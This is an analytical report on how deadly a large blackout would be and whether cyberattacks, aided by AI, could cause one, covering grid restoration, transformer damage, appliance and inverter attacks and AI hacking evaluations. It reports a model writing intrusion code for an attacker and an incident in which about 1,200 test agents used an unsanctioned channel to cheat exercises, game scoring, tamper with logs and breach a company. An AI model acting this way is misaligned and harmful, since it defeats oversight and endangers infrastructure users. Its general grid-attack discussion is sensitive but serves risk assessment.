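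The estimate could be too low mainly because Puerto Rico had outside help. It received fuel, generators and repair crews from the mainland, and by the end of December about 216,000 more people had flown out than in. If a whole country lost power, there might be no unaffected region nearby with enough supplies or room for the sick. Other countries could send aid, but it would have to serve a population thirty times larger than Puerto Rico's.

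### Whether each extra day is more dangerous

The data so far don't show that a blackout grows more dangerous per day as fuel, clean water and medicine run out. Death rates per person-day without power are surprisingly close across these events. Iberia had about 8 excess deaths per million person-days, New York about 11 and Texas about 22. Puerto Rico had about 12 in the first eleven days, assuming everyone was without power, and between 5 and 11 over the whole period.

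Puerto Rico's death rate fell back toward normal over time. Rivera and Rolke found that it was 52% above normal in the first eleven days, 27% in October, 15% in November and 6% in December. The early rate includes people killed by the hurricane itself, and the frailest may have died early. Hospitals and some households also regained power, and aid kept arriving. The pattern was similar in Florida's nursing homes after Hurricane Irma, also in 2017. *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* found that residents of homes that lost power were about 25% more likely to die within a week of the storm, but only about 10% more likely to die within 30 days.

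These rates allow a rough estimate of deaths in a blackout of intermediate length. If 100 million people had no power for 30 days (3 billion person-days), between 15,000 and 66,000 would die at 5 to 22 deaths per million person-days. The same method gives about 7,000 to 31,000 deaths for two weeks.

Both ranges assume that help arrives roughly as it did in past disasters. If it didn't, a blackout twice as long would probably cause more than twice as many deaths, because hospitals, water companies and dialysis centres would run out of fuel within days of one another. No modern blackout has tested this. Claims that most of a population would die in a year-long outage are therefore based on assumptions about what happens after supplies fail, not on a measured death rate.

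## Whether a cyberattack can black out a large region for weeks

The death estimates for a blackout affecting 100 million people assume an outage lasting days or weeks. GovAI estimates that an attack on the US grid would have to leave around 100 million people without power for roughly a week to cause $100 billion in damage. It describes this as about 10,000 times more disruptive than any grid cyberattack on record.

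### How large the blackout would have to be

We can check GovAI's comparison by counting person-days without power. A week-long blackout affecting 100 million people is 700 million person-days. The 2015 attack in Ukraine caused outages of one to six hours, which total between 10,000 and 58,000 person-days. The blackout GovAI describes would therefore be about 12,000 to 73,000 times larger. GovAI's figure of "four orders of magnitude" is right if most Ukrainian customers lost power for close to six hours, and otherwise a little low.

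A more recent attack may have been larger. Xage's *Cyber Attack News* (2026) reports that the United States used cyber operations to disrupt power in Caracas in January 2026, during the capture of Venezuela's president, and that power returned quickly. If all of the roughly three million people in and around the city lost power for three hours, which is probably an overestimate, the total would be 375,000 person-days, nearly 2,000 times fewer than in GovAI's scenario.

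The cost estimate also looks reasonable, at about $143 of damage per person per day. A report by the security company Dragos and the consultancy Brattle Group put the damage at nearly $39 million a day if 100,000 customers lost power, according to Energy Central's *Grid-scale battery energy storage systems face heightened risk of cyberattack*. At 2.5 people per customer, that is about $156 per person per day.

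The table estimates deaths for blackouts of several sizes, using the death rates from past blackouts, 5 to 22 per million person-days. The $10 billion row assumes the same cost per person-day as GovAI's estimate.

| Blackout | Person-days | Deaths at past rates |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | 10,000 to 58,000 | 0 to 1 |
| Northeastern US and Canada, 2003 | 60 million | 300 to 1,300 |
| $10 billion blackout | 70 million | 350 to 1,500 |
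| $100 billion blackout | 700 million | 3,500 to 15,000 |
| 100 million people for 30 days | 3 billion | 15,000 to 66,000 |

The accidental blackout of 2003 affected half as many people as GovAI's scenario and lasted about a sixth as long, so it was only about 12 times smaller. To match the scenario, an attacker would mainly have to make the blackout last longer.

### Why starting a blackout is easier

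GovAI analyses two ways to cause a blackout on this scale. An attacker could physically damage critical equipment, or trigger a cascading blackout and then sustain it.

An attacker who causes a few large enough failures can start a cascade, in which the grid's own protective relays cause most of the outage by disconnecting more equipment. Accidents have triggered cascades several times. In April 2025, the modern grid serving more than 50 million people in Spain and Portugal collapsed. *Iberian blackout* (Feingold and Beato, 2025) reported that a cyberattack was not to blame, though many people had suspected hackers.

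Most disturbances don't spread, because engineers design grids to survive the sudden loss of any one major component and keep spare generation ready. Byron Tomes argues in *Electric Grid Cyberattack* (2024), a tentative analysis written during a two-week research project, that an attacker hoping to collapse the grid by damaging generators would need to strike when demand was high and reserves were low. Even then, many things would have to go wrong for the defenders.

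In *Shedding Light on Inconsistencies in Grid Cybersecurity* (2023), Singer, Pandey and colleagues simulated several kinds of attack on the grid under normal and emergency conditions. They found that attacks on the circuit breakers in substations (the sites where lines meet and voltages change) were much more feasible during an emergency, and might need to hit significantly fewer substations than earlier models suggested. A heatwave or severe freeze could therefore make a cascading failure easier to start, and could also make the resulting blackout deadlier. But an attacker who waits for one has to keep its access secret until then.

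The size of the US power system makes a national blackout harder to cause. The Council on Foreign Relations counts 3,300 utilities and 55,000 substations. CSIS's *Iran Conflict Heightens Cyber Threats to U.S. Energy Infrastructure* counts more than 7,300 power plants and argues that fragmented regulation makes the system more vulnerable. Fragmentation may help an attacker break into one utility, but it makes it harder to black out a third of the country, because an attack that works at one utility may fail at the next. The mainland United States also has three main grids with only limited connections between them, so a cascading failure in one doesn't easily spread to the others.

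### Why keeping the power off is harder

Tomes writes that engineers can usually reverse a cascading blackout within 24 hours. To make the blackout last a week, an attacker would have to repeatedly stop them from restoring power in many places, after losing the advantage of surprise. By then, operators would be cutting remote connections, changing passwords and sending staff to work on site.

Grid operators in the United States must keep restoration plans and regularly test the power stations they rely on for a black start, but tests don't guarantee that those stations will work in a real blackout. When a storm blacked out the whole state of South Australia in 2016, both stations contracted to restart the grid failed. Operators used a power line from the neighbouring state instead, and most customers who could be reconnected had power again within about eight hours. During the Texas freeze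 of 2021, which came within minutes of collapsing the state's grid, more than half of the black-start units had trouble running at some point. If the grid had collapsed, Texas might have waited much longer for power than South Australia did, because its links to other grids are small.

A large blackout can also leave some areas with power. In the 2003 blackout, an electrical island in western New York kept running, and operators used it to help restart the surrounding grid. An attacker who wanted a long blackout would need to black out such islands too, or stop crews from extending them.

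Manual operation also makes a long blackout harder to cause. The Ukrainian utilities restored power by hand within hours in 2015, although the attack had ruined some of their communications equipment and they had to run parts of the network manually for months. But those networks were fairly small. Running a grid for 100 million people by telephone and with crews at substations would take far more staff, and utilities might not have enough trained people.

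The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, report that utilities have long sent line crews to help each other repair damage after disasters. Those crews know how to replace poles and wires. After a cyberattack, utilities would also need experts who could tell whether a relay or a control computer was safe to use, and every utility with similar equipment might want to keep its own experts at home.

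This kind of doubt may be the attacker's best way to prolong a blackout. Tomes suggests that limited damage could make operators reluctant to reconnect equipment for fear of breaking more. The hackers who cut power in Kyiv in 2016 tried a more dangerous tactic, using malware to try to disable protective relays after causing the outage, so that crews might restore power by hand without protection. The attempt failed because of programming errors, but operators facing a similar attack today would have good reason to check their relays before switching anything back on.

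Those checks could take a long time. Suppose, for illustration, that crews had to inspect 2,000 substations and each inspection took one crew a day. With 200 crews, the work would take ten days. Most customers would get power back sooner, since operators would start with the most important substations, but a blackout might still last for days with hardly any broken equipment.

The British power plant that hackers shut down for four days in 2026 may be an example of such caution. TrendAI's *UK Power Facility Cyberattack Shutdown* suggests that staff might have kept it offline while they checked its systems. But the plant was reportedly small, and the wider electricity supply was not at risk, so nobody needed to hurry. If hospitals were running out of fuel, operators would probably accept more risk to restore power.

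### What it would take to destroy equipment

An attacker who destroyed equipment would not have to keep disrupting repairs day after day. The best-known evidence that hackers could destroy equipment is the 2007 Aurora test, in which the US Department of Homeland Security and Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a generator using only commands to its electrical controls.

The test didn't show that a hacker could easily do the same to a working power station. Tomes notes that the staff had turned off all the protective equipment beforehand, whereas a real attacker would have to disable it secretly. Dragos has questioned whether the attack would be feasible outside a controlled test, though it considers subtler tampering with protective settings more realistic. US regulators also asked utilities to fix the design flaw, according to Electricity Forum's *US power plants vulnerable to cyberattack*,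 but some utilities may not have complied.

When protection fails, an accident can wreck a power plant. In 2009 a violent failure at Russia's Sayano-Shushenskaya hydroelectric plant killed 75 people and destroyed most of the plant. Poor maintenance contributed, so an attacker could not count on repeating it elsewhere. Losing one plant also isn't enough to keep a region dark. Tomes thinks it very plausible that operators could replace the output of damaged generators within 24 hours by using reserves and undamaged plants. A long blackout would therefore require damage at many plants, as in a scenario from the insurer Lloyd's in which malware damages fifty generators.

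Some warnings cite attacks that only disrupted infrastructure as evidence that hackers could destroy it. The 2015 attack in Ukraine ruined only some control equipment, not the generators, lines or large transformers, yet *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) presents it as a demonstration that hackers could destroy infrastructure such as electric grids.

Large transformers are the most worrying equipment to lose. They change the voltage so that electricity can travel long distances, and they weigh up to several hundred tonnes. Manufacturers build many of them to order, and in the mid-2020s utilities commonly waited two to four years for a new one, although an emergency order might be filled sooner. Idaho National Laboratory's *Securing the Modern Grid Federal Investments Digitization and Supply Chain Strategy* (2026) warns that the United States lacks domestic capacity to make the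 largest type, so replacements would have to come by sea.

Utilities don't have to wait that long for every failure, because they keep some spares and have agreements to share them. In a 2012 exercise, American engineers moved a set of specially designed emergency transformers from St. Louis to Houston, then installed and energised them, all in less than six days. But the crews had prepared in advance and had to replace only one transformer. If dozens failed in the same week, utilities would compete for the same spares, specialist vehicles and installation teams.

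An attacker would first have to break the transformers. Besides protective relays, many large transformers have mechanical safety devices that respond to pressure or heat without using software. Overheating usually takes time, which gives operators a chance to react. An attacker would need to defeat several of these safeguards at each site, and their details vary between sites.

Even physical damage to transformers may not cause a blackout. In 2013, gunmen shot at a substation near San Jose, California, and disabled 17 large transformers. Repairs took about a month, but the utility rerouted power and avoided a major outage. One substation is a small part of the grid, so we can't infer from this attack what would happen if attackers hit many substations at once.

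#### The claim about nine substations

An influential analysis by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates the US transmission grid, found that attackers could cause a coast-to-coast blackout by knocking out nine critical substations on a hot summer day. The analysis is unpublished, but the *Wall Street Journal* described it in 2014. A memo quoted in the article warned of a blackout of at least 18 months if attackers destroyed nine substations and a transformer factory.

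The claim that an attack could start a large blackout is much more credible than the claim about how long it would last. The analysis concerned physical attacks and simulated the loss of the sites. Outsiders can't check its assumptions because the commission never published it. But the grids' designers plan for the loss of one or a few major components, not several well-chosen ones at once, so a wide cascade of failures on a day of heavy demand is quite possible.

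An 18-month blackout is far less plausible. If nine substations were destroyed, the country would still have nearly all its power plants and lines. Engineers could divide the grid into smaller islands, bypass some of the damage and ration electricity where supply fell short. Some areas might have serious shortages for months, but most people would not be without power for the full 18 months.

Counting person-days also equates months of rationing with a complete blackout that has the same total, although the blackout is deadlier. Suppose a region of 100 million people could meet only 80% of its demand for a month, and utilities took turns cutting off different districts. On average, 20 million people would be without power at any moment, which adds up to 600 million person-days. That is close to GovAI's 700 million, but far fewer people would probably die, because each household would lose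 power for a few hours at a time and utilities could spare hospitals and water pumps.

Official assessments haven't settled whether a cyberattack could black out a large region for weeks. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed them in its 2019 report *Critical Infrastructure Protection*. It reported that cyberattacks could cause widespread outages, but that limitations in the assessments left the scale uncertain.

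### Hijacked appliances, inverters and batteries

Attackers might hack water heaters, air conditioners and electric car chargers rather than the utilities' own computers. These appliances use a lot of power, and many connect to the internet. If an attacker switched on a huge number of them at once, demand would jump and the grid's frequency would fall.

*BlackIoT*, a 2018 paper, simulated attacks using hijacked appliances and found that they could cause local outages and, in the worst cases, large-scale blackouts. SecureWorld quoted the researchers as arguing that an attacker wouldn't need to know how the grid was laid out. They added that an attacker could easily repeat the attack, and might create a persistent blackout by disrupting the grid's restart (the "black start").

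Later studies that modelled the grid's defences in more detail were more reassuring. According to *MaDIoT 2.0* (2022), earlier research showed that existing protection prevents any large-scale harm from these attacks. Singer and colleagues found that the attacks were much less feasible on realistic networks than on those used in previous simulations, and needed significantly more hijacked devices. According to Carnegie Mellon University, where several of Singer's co-authors work, the original analysis suggested that a small jump in demand could cause a blackout, but later work found that a jump five times as large had only a minimal impact.

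The Carnegie Mellon team traced such disagreements to five faults in how researchers model grids:

- They use simplified networks without the spare capacity that real grids must have.
- They give attackers implausible amounts of access, such as control of every sensor in a region.
- They study only normal conditions and ignore emergencies.
- They leave out defences such as reserve power and automatic load shedding, in which relays cut off some customers to save the rest of the grid.
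- They include these defences but model them incorrectly, for example by making power stations respond at an unrealistic speed.

Correcting these faults made appliance attacks look harder but made attacks on substations during emergencies look easier. The team also surveyed 18 specialists in grid security, who disagreed widely about how likely and how damaging the different attacks would be. On many questions their average confidence was below 25%. Relying on a single simulation, whether alarming or reassuring, therefore ignores much of the uncertainty.

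Studies also differ in what they count as a successful attack. *Delay Attacks on the German Smart Metering Infrastructure* (2026) cites an analysis of continental Europe in which an attack succeeds once the grid's frequency falls far enough to trigger load shedding. But load shedding cuts power to some districts to prevent a wider collapse, and if this works, those districts get power back once the grid has recovered.

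*Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids* (Maksud and Lakshminarayana, 2025) simulated sudden jumps in demand on a model of Great Britain's transmission grid released by its operator. In every reported case where a jump was large enough to trigger load shedding, relays cut off about 5% of demand and the frequency settled again. If that 5% were spread evenly, roughly three million people would lose power, probably for hours. The simulations assumed that the attacker already controlled the appliances causing the jumps, and they mostly tested a single jump rather than a long series of attacks.

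These results also weaken the claim by Hendrycks and colleagues that hijacked thermostats could burn out transformers. The studies mainly cover frequency, overloaded lines and lost supply, so they don't directly rule it out. But the damage would last for years only if relays left overheating transformers connected at many sites.

Some risk remains. *MaDIoT 2.0* argues that an attacker who knew more about the grid and its current state could carry out more sophisticated attacks, but these would lose one of the method's main advantages, that it required little expertise. The claim about black starts also deserves more attention than the original claim about healthy grids, because a newly restarted island is easy to overload. However, operators can choose which districts to reconnect and how quickly.

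In 2019 an official at the National Renewable Energy Laboratory thought attacks through appliances were unlikely but could become more likely (Route Fifty, 2019). There are certainly more devices to hijack now. A task force of engineers lists connected appliances and inverters among the grid's weak points in *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues, 2026). However, the real attacks on power grids that they emphasise are still the Ukrainian ones of 2015 and 2016, which hit utilities directly.

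Solar inverters and large batteries are a more serious concern than kitchen appliances. An inverter converts the current from solar panels or batteries into the form the grid uses, and its maker can often update it over the internet. Idaho National Laboratory says that Chinese manufacturers produce 70% to 90% of essential grid components such as inverters, batteries and control systems. An attacker who compromised one large manufacturer might therefore reach equipment at many utilities at once. In November 2024 a remote command from China disabled solar inverters in the United States and elsewhere, apparently over a commercial dispute. The incident showed that remote shutdowns across several countries are possible, though it didn't cause a blackout.

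In September 2026 Batteries International reported on a model of an attack through grid batteries that causes a cascading blackout in less than two minutes without damaging any battery. The model comes from a company that sells security and so has an interest in alarming results. Even if the grid would collapse that fast, we could infer little about how long the blackout would last. Undamaged batteries might even help restart the grid once operators trusted them again.

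Batteries can make the worst case worse if attackers take them over, but they otherwise protect the grid. In Maksud and Lakshminarayana's simulations, adding fast-responding batteries let the grid absorb a jump in demand about 50% larger before load shedding began.

An attacker could try to prolong a blackout by permanently disabling inverters, which owners would then have to replace. Operators could restart a region with plenty of conventional power stations without most of its solar panels, but if the region got most of its power from solar panels and batteries, the shortage could last for weeks. This risk will grow in places that retire their conventional power stations.

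### Why the number of targets matters most

GovAI found no single technical step that would stop an attacker in either pathway. It concluded that the main constraint appeared to be operational capacity, because the attacker would have to coordinate many different skills across attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets. That fits the engineering evidence. Hackers have already broken into utilities, opened circuit breakers, wiped computers and attacked relays, but nobody has done all of this at a hundred sites in the same week and kept going while defenders responded.

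It also helps reconcile GovAI's estimate with the claim about nine substations. A few well-chosen failures might start a cascade when the grid is already strained, but keeping 100 million people without power for a week would take far more, because crews could otherwise restart the grid around the damage.

More preparation time helps attackers only up to a point, because they lose access to some sites while breaking into others. Suppose a group breaks into ten new sites a month and loses 10% of its sites each month, as utilities replace equipment or find the intruders. Its total would never rise above 100, however long it kept going, because at 100 it would lose ten sites a month, as many as it gained. To hold 300 sites, the group would have to break into new ones three times as fast or lose access at a third of the rate.

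A larger operation is also harder to hide. If each of 100 intrusions had only a 0.1% chance of discovery each month, and discoveries were independent, the chance of all of them staying secret for a year would be about 30%. One discovery could lead the government to warn every other utility. This happened in 2024, when US agencies revealed that the Chinese group Volt Typhoon had kept access to some American infrastructure for at least five years. The case shows that a state can hold on to some targets for a long time, but also that such an operation may be exposed before the state uses it.

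GovAI thinks that leading states may already have the capacity for a $100 billion attack. There is a little public evidence that states have planned large-scale attacks. The United States reportedly prepared an operation called Nitro Zeus to disable Iran's air defences, communications and parts of its power grid if nuclear talks failed. Tomes points out that American officials had reasons to exaggerate the operation to journalists, and that no outsider knows whether it would have worked.

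The main way around the constraint is to exploit a weakness that many targets share, such as a flaw in a widely used relay or in the systems of a company that controls thousands of batteries. But the attacker would still need to know what a command would do at each site, and defenders could reverse any central change they found. Shared weaknesses therefore help more with starting a blackout than with prolonging it, unless they let the attacker destroy equipment.

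On this evidence, a leading state with years of preparation could plausibly cut power to 100 million people for a week, although much would have to go right. A month-long blackout of that size is harder to justify. It would probably require destroying many transformers or other slow-to-replace equipment, or blocking repairs, for example through a war. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists attacks on the grid among the threats its researchers modelled in 2025, before the most capable hacking models of 2026 existed. Those newer models could greatly reduce the number of people needed for an attack, but the attackers would still have to break the same number of transformers.

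### Why a $10 billion attack is easier

GovAI considers $10 billion attacks "qualitatively easier" than $100 billion ones. At the same cost per person-day, a $10 billion attack would have to cause about 70 million person-days without power, for example 70 million people for one day or 10 million for a week. A one-day blackout of that size would be only slightly larger than the accidental blackout of 2003. An attacker could cause this much damage even if engineers restored power as quickly as they usually do, and so would not need to keep the power off, which is the hardest part of the larger attack.

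Some attackers might cause an even smaller blackout. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) includes a scenario in which an attacker cuts power to about one million customers, hoping to cause billions of dollars in losses without making retaliation certain. Assuming 2.5 people per customer and GovAI's implied cost per person, a blackout of that size would cost about $360 million a day. It would have to last most of a week to cost $2 billion, unless it hit customers with unusually high outage costs.

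GovAI therefore suggests that $10 billion attacks may be more useful for deciding when an AI model needs extra safeguards. It argues that a model able to help less skilled attackers cause $100 billion in damage to the grid would probably pose more serious risks in other areas too, so a company that waited for that capability would add safeguards late. If people died at the same rates as in past blackouts, a $10 billion attack could still kill several hundred people or more, well above the threshold of 50 in the California and New York laws.

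## Whether AI removes the limit on how many targets can be hit

Before AI, the number of industrial sites an attacker could damage depended largely on how many experts it could employ, because people had to study each plant separately. The shortage of these experts is a large part of the limit on operational capacity that makes a long, widespread blackout so hard to cause. AI has already reduced the expert work needed for simple attacks on common equipment. There is much less evidence that it can replace the people who work out how to break a particular plant.

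### The labour behind an industrial attack

Stuxnet shows how much labour this work can take. Symantec, a security company that analysed the code, estimated that five to ten core developers could have written it in about six months, which is 2.5 to 5 person-years. That estimate leaves out testers, managers, the spies who learned how the Iranian plant worked and the people who built the replica. The attack broke roughly 1,000 centrifuges at one site. Development had begun by 2005, about four years before most of that damage.

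If 100 different plants each needed a team like Stuxnet's, writing the code alone would take 250 to 500 person-years. Most attacks would need far less work than Stuxnet, whose makers wanted to damage a guarded nuclear site for months without anyone noticing. But even the hackers who cut power in Ukraine in 2015 had spent at least six months inside the networks of three electricity companies.

Finding possible targets takes much less work. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) reports that from September to November 2025, Cato Networks, another security company, recorded more than 235,000 automated attempts to read data from industrial devices at 14,426 internet addresses. All the attempts to change data on the devices came from a single machine.

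Two cases from Israel show that knowledge of machinery matters. At a food producer, an intruder changed valve settings in a way that destroyed a refrigeration system's compressors, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water plants, deleted itself because of a logic error before it could do harm. Knowledge of the machinery seems to explain only part of the difference, though Help Net Security attributes all of it to that. ZionSiphon's makers had left the harmful part unfinished, which suggests that they didn't know enough about water treatment. But the error that made it delete itself was an ordinary bug, and AI models are good at finding bugs.

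Attackers had started to save labour by reusing tools before AI could help much. Dragos dates the first reusable framework for attacking industrial systems to 2021. With reusable tools, the work depends less on the number of sites and more on the number of different system designs those sites use.

### Which parts of the work AI can do

AI is most useful for the parts of an attack that involve reading and writing. An attacker can give a model manuals, network maps and stolen files, then ask it to explain them or write code. Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks said in Sabin's *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026) that attackers might once have had to obtain a device or study its manuals before targeting it. The AI-generated script that hackers used in 2026 against a device common in water systems probably saved them some of that work.

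An intrusion at the water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, shows both what AI can add to an attack and how it can fail. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified attacker broke into nine Mexican government bodies, using Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for much of the technical work. Claude wrote the 17,000-line program that the attacker used after breaking in, and improved it during the intrusion. At Monterrey, the attacker was looking for data to steal until the network turned out to be connected to industrial equipment. Claude identified that connection as a valuable target. When the attacker told Claude to break through, it tried guessing passwords and failed. Dragos, which investigated, found no evidence that the attacker saw anything on the industrial side of the connection.

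Help Net Security considers the failed attack worthless but thinks it mattered that Claude recognised the target, because this gave the attacker knowledge that had been scarce. This is fair, but recognising the target is a small part of what someone must know to damage a water plant. Good passwords were enough to stop the attack, though newer models might have found another way in.

AI has more trouble with facts that nobody has written down. Staff may have replaced a valve, switched off an alarm or adopted a manual procedure without updating the plant's drawings. An attacker also needs to know how the equipment will respond, which is why Stuxnet's makers tested their code on real centrifuges. An AI model could learn some of this from records on the plant's network and might build a simulation from them. But collecting enough data to make the simulation accurate would take time and risk discovery.

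The work that AI can't do determines how many more sites a team can attack. If AI takes over a share *a* of the expert work at each site, at negligible cost, the same team can prepare more sites by a factor of

1 / (1 − a)

When AI does half the work, the team can prepare twice as many sites. When AI does 90%, it can prepare ten times as many, and at 99%, a hundred times as many. A state with enough experts for ten sites a year would need AI to do 90% of the work before it could prepare 100 a year. Making the AI faster at its share wouldn't help, since people would still spend just as long on the rest. The limit would disappear only if AI could do nearly everything, or if the sites were so similar that experts needed to study just a few.

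### Tests on simulated industrial systems

Researchers have begun to measure how much of an industrial attack AI can handle. In October, Sabin (2026) reported in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* that Frenos, a security company, had tested ten AI models. Frenos gave the models information about possible targets and asked them to work out the steps to achieve a particular objective. It ran nearly 17,000 tests, including 2,520 attempts to build a complete attack plan.

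The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses two simulated networks to test whether models can also carry out an attack. "The Last Ones" requires a 32-step attack on a corporate network. "Cooling Tower" requires a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both.

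| Tester | Task | Model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frenos | Plan a complete attack on an industrial system | Best three of the ten models | About 90% |
| Frenos | Same | Three models that Frenos considered to be at the frontier | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Frenos | Same | Strongest open-weight model from outside the US | 36.2% |
| Frenos | Same | Strongest US open-weight model | 5.2% |
| AISI | Attack a simulated industrial control system | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | 3 of 10 attempts |
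| AISI | Take over a simulated corporate network | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | 6 of 10 attempts |
| AISI | Same | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts |

Frenos didn't name the models, so outsiders can't tell whether the weaker ones lacked the skill or refused to help. The best results matter most for an upper bound, because a capable attacker would use the best model it could get. The 36% open-weight result is also a concern, because anyone can download such a model and run it privately, where its maker can't cut them off.

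However, the Frenos models only had to produce plans, not gather information about the target or carry out the plans against equipment that might behave unexpectedly. On the other hand, Harry Thomas, a co-founder of Frenos, told Sabin that the researchers had used a relatively simple setup to guide the models and that a better one could have improved the scores.

AISI's tests come closer to a real attack, but ten attempts are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate on Cooling Tower runs from about 7% to 65%. The networks were small, and the models didn't have to break in or avoid detection because AISI gave them access at the start and there were no defenders. The plant was simulated, so the test couldn't show whether the attack would have damaged real machinery.

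An earlier version of Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary computer network before it reached the industrial part, so AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking operational technology. Stronger models, including OpenAI's Astra, have come out since the May results.

A 30% success rate could be enough for a large attack if failures had no consequences for the attacker. Agents that attacked 300 sites like Cooling Tower would succeed at about 90, within the dozens to hundreds of targets that GovAI thinks a $100 billion attack on the grid would require. On a real grid, though, the roughly 210 failures would give defenders many chances to notice the campaign and warn others. However, Sabin points out that industrial systems can be sensitive to unexpected commands, so even a failed attack might disrupt some of them.

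AISI also measures the length of hacking tasks that models can complete, using the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, which means nearly sixfold growth each year, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than that trend predicted. The longest task in the test would take an expert 12 hours, while six months of one expert's work is about 1,000 hours. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, models would need about two and a half years to go from 12-hour tasks to 1,000-hour ones. This is a rough guide because AISI's tasks involve breaking into software and don't test knowledge of turbines or water treatment.

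### What happened when 1,200 agents worked together

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best evidence of what many agents can do at once. OpenAI had been testing the agents on hacking exercises called ExploitGym. Two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, later investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, each in a separate test environment, communicated through an unsanctioned channel between July 7 and 13. Within four hours they had developed a way to cheat on all the exercises. They then worked together for days on ways to make the scoring system accept the cheats, and some tried to tamper with logs.

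About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and the whole group exchanged more than 70,000 messages, or nearly 60 per agent, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the scoring worked. At least one agent recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part.

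This is strong evidence that AI can make coordination easier. A government using 700 human hackers in one operation would have to recruit them, manage them and keep them quiet. The agents organised themselves without instructions, and a trick found by one could quickly spread to the others. Any estimate of operational capacity that assumes a human manager for every few attackers is probably out of date.

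But the agents concentrated on one company, whereas an attack on a national grid would have to succeed at many different companies. Sharing a trick helps most when the targets are alike. One cheat could work across ExploitGym because the exercises had much more in common than utilities do. The agents could also keep trying after they failed, but someone who fails to damage a generator may trip its safety system, shut the plant down and alert the staff.

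The Hugging Face attack didn't involve any physical plant. As far as is publicly known, neither did the other break-ins by AI agents during tests in 2026, so these incidents provide little evidence about whether agents can damage machinery. OpenAI also supplied the computing power, so the agents didn't have to pay for it, steal it or hide it.

The investigation suggests that an attack by many agents could be hard to reconstruct. noze reports that 7% of the transcripts examined were spoofed. If a utility couldn't trust its records of what intruders had done, it might have to check more equipment before restoring service.

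Criminals don't yet seem to have handed their attacks over to AI. Orange Cyberdefense, a French security company, tracked 7,500 extortion hacks in nine months of 2026 and found that AI had run none of them. But the company counts victims listed on the websites where gangs threaten to publish stolen data, and those sites reveal little about the methods used. AI may therefore have played a larger part in some attacks than outsiders could see. The finding also doesn't rule out that gangs used AI to help with attacks they ran themselves.

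The number of victims has risen quickly. Orange counted 4,685 in the first nine months of 2025, so if the two figures are comparable, the increase was about 60% in a year. AI could be one reason, but the count also rose by 89% in 2023, when AI was much less useful to hackers, so we can't infer much about AI's effect from the recent increase.

### Estimating the risk to two American utilities

Two teams have tried to calculate how much harm AI adds. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, led by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI and published in December 2025, models nine kinds of attack, including two on US electricity companies by highly capable groups such as state hacking units. In the smaller attack, tens of thousands of a regional utility's roughly 500,000 customers lose power for hours or days. The larger attack is the million-customer blackout described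 earlier, in which the attackers disconnect about 30 substations of a utility that covers several states.

The team used essentially the same formula for expected yearly harm as Anterola and colleagues, but split the number of attempts into the number of groups and the attempts each group makes. It first estimated the inputs for a world in which AI gives attackers no useful help. It then asked how those inputs would change if attackers had a model that could solve certain problems from two public hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench.

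Even AI at the skill level of late 2025 raised the expected cost of both grid attacks. Costs across the nine models were generally higher with an AI that could solve the hardest problems in both tests. For the larger utility, the explanation was that AI in 2025 couldn't yet help much with sophisticated break-ins, while the stronger AI probably could. More groups also targeted large utilities with the stronger AI, but the number of successful attacks still grew less there than at small ones.

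These results depend heavily on who made the estimates. Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI on ransomware attacks against small businesses. For the grid attacks, the team used five simulated experts, all played by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and one human specialist checked their answers for implausible values. The team also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware case to compare them with the human experts. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower, and the human experts expected a much larger increase in total cost. If the simulated experts underestimated the grid attacks in the same way, the figures for the two utilities are too low.

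The stronger AI is also less hypothetical now. The SaferAI team used a best Cybench score of 55%. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues put the best score at about 93% and rejected the test as too easy.

The calculation's main weakness as an upper bound is that each attack in it hits only one utility. It can allow for more attacks or a higher success rate, but not for one group blacking out twenty utilities on the same day. The team also warns that experts who estimate average damage may not properly account for rare catastrophes.

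### Why another estimate puts infrastructure near zero

Anterola and colleagues calculated the harm from giving the public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview. Their total was $67.9 billion a year, and disruption of critical infrastructure contributed only about $0.01 billion. We can reproduce the smaller number from four inputs:

60 × 0.02 × 0.002 × $3 billion = $7.2 million

They assume that attackers attempt 60 such disruptions a year without AI and that AI adds 2% more attempts, or 1.2 a year. Each extra attempt has a 0.2% chance of success, and a success costs $3 billion. AI would therefore cause one additional successful attack about every 400 years.

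The success rate is so low because they think AI would mostly attract less skilled attackers to these targets, nearly all of whom would fail. They assume that a model like Mythos Preview gives little help to states, whose operations also require rare access, long-term stealth and a strategic reason to attack. In their estimate, existing attackers succeed in 10% of attempts, with or without AI.

The table shows what happens to the added harm when these assumptions change. Only the first row uses Anterola and colleagues' values.

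| Assumption | Extra attempts a year | Chance that each succeeds | Added harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published values | 1.2 | 0.2% | $7.2 million |
| AI doubles the number of attempts | 60 | 0.2% | $360 million |
| New attackers succeed as often as existing ones | 1.2 | 10% | $360 million |
| Both of these changes | 60 | 10% | $18 billion |
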